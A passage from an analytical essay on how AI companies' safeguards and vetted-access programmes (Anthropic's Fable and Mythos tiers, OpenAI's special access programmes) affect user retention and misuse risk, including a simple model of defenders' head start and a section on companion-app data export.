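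After Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was partly because Anthropic had relaxed the rule to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model. Fewer interruptions should give people less reason to leave, but relaxing a rule can increase the harm from those who stay. The announcement does not report how many users stayed or left.

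#### Access for vetted users

Anthropic also offers the same model at two levels of restriction. Claude Fable is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open only to approved users. Access to Mythos has widened since June, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

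A company can also share a capability without giving customers direct access to the model. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their own code for weaknesses. This helped them with defence without giving them a less restricted chatbot that they could ask for anything.

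OpenAI similarly offers verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for tasks such as analysing malicious software. From June 2026, it required individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on stronger account security, which makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. In biology, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so an independent scientist would still face the standard safeguards.

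Vetting probably does more to preserve benefits than to prevent harm. Most people who pass are professionals with legitimate work who would have done little damage if they had switched to an open-weight model. The people most likely to misuse such a model are unlikely to apply. A successful programme could therefore keep thousands of customers but barely change the break-even calculation.

For cybersecurity, early access can also reduce harm if defenders use it to fix weaknesses before attackers obtain a similar model. Commey gives the chance that they do so within a period of τ years, after which everyone gets the model:

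μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of succeeding. Extending it indefinitely barely helps, because attackers have usually found a substitute long before defenders finish.

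Vetting can also deter or delay users. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could discourage organisations with confidential work. Anthropic has developed a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead. Applications take time, and a company under attack may need help within hours. Commey suggests that providers could prepare an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to one case and with records that nobody can secretly alter.

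In describing these programmes, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports an effect on retention. Because Anthropic is admitting life scientists in stages, it could compare those it admits early with similar applicants who are still waiting. If the early group used other companies' models less, the programme would probably be the reason.

#### Notice and data export

Chinese companion users received notice and data exports. These measures protect people from losing years of records overnight, but may not keep them on a supervised service, because an exported history makes it easier to recreate a companion anywhere, including on a home computer. The study of these users did not compare them with people who received no notice or had no way to save their data, so it can't show whether these measures affected retention.

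A provider could reduce this risk by offering to transfer the companion and its history to a supervised service. ByteDance did not promise this when it pointed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, and a similar product was not enough for some of them.
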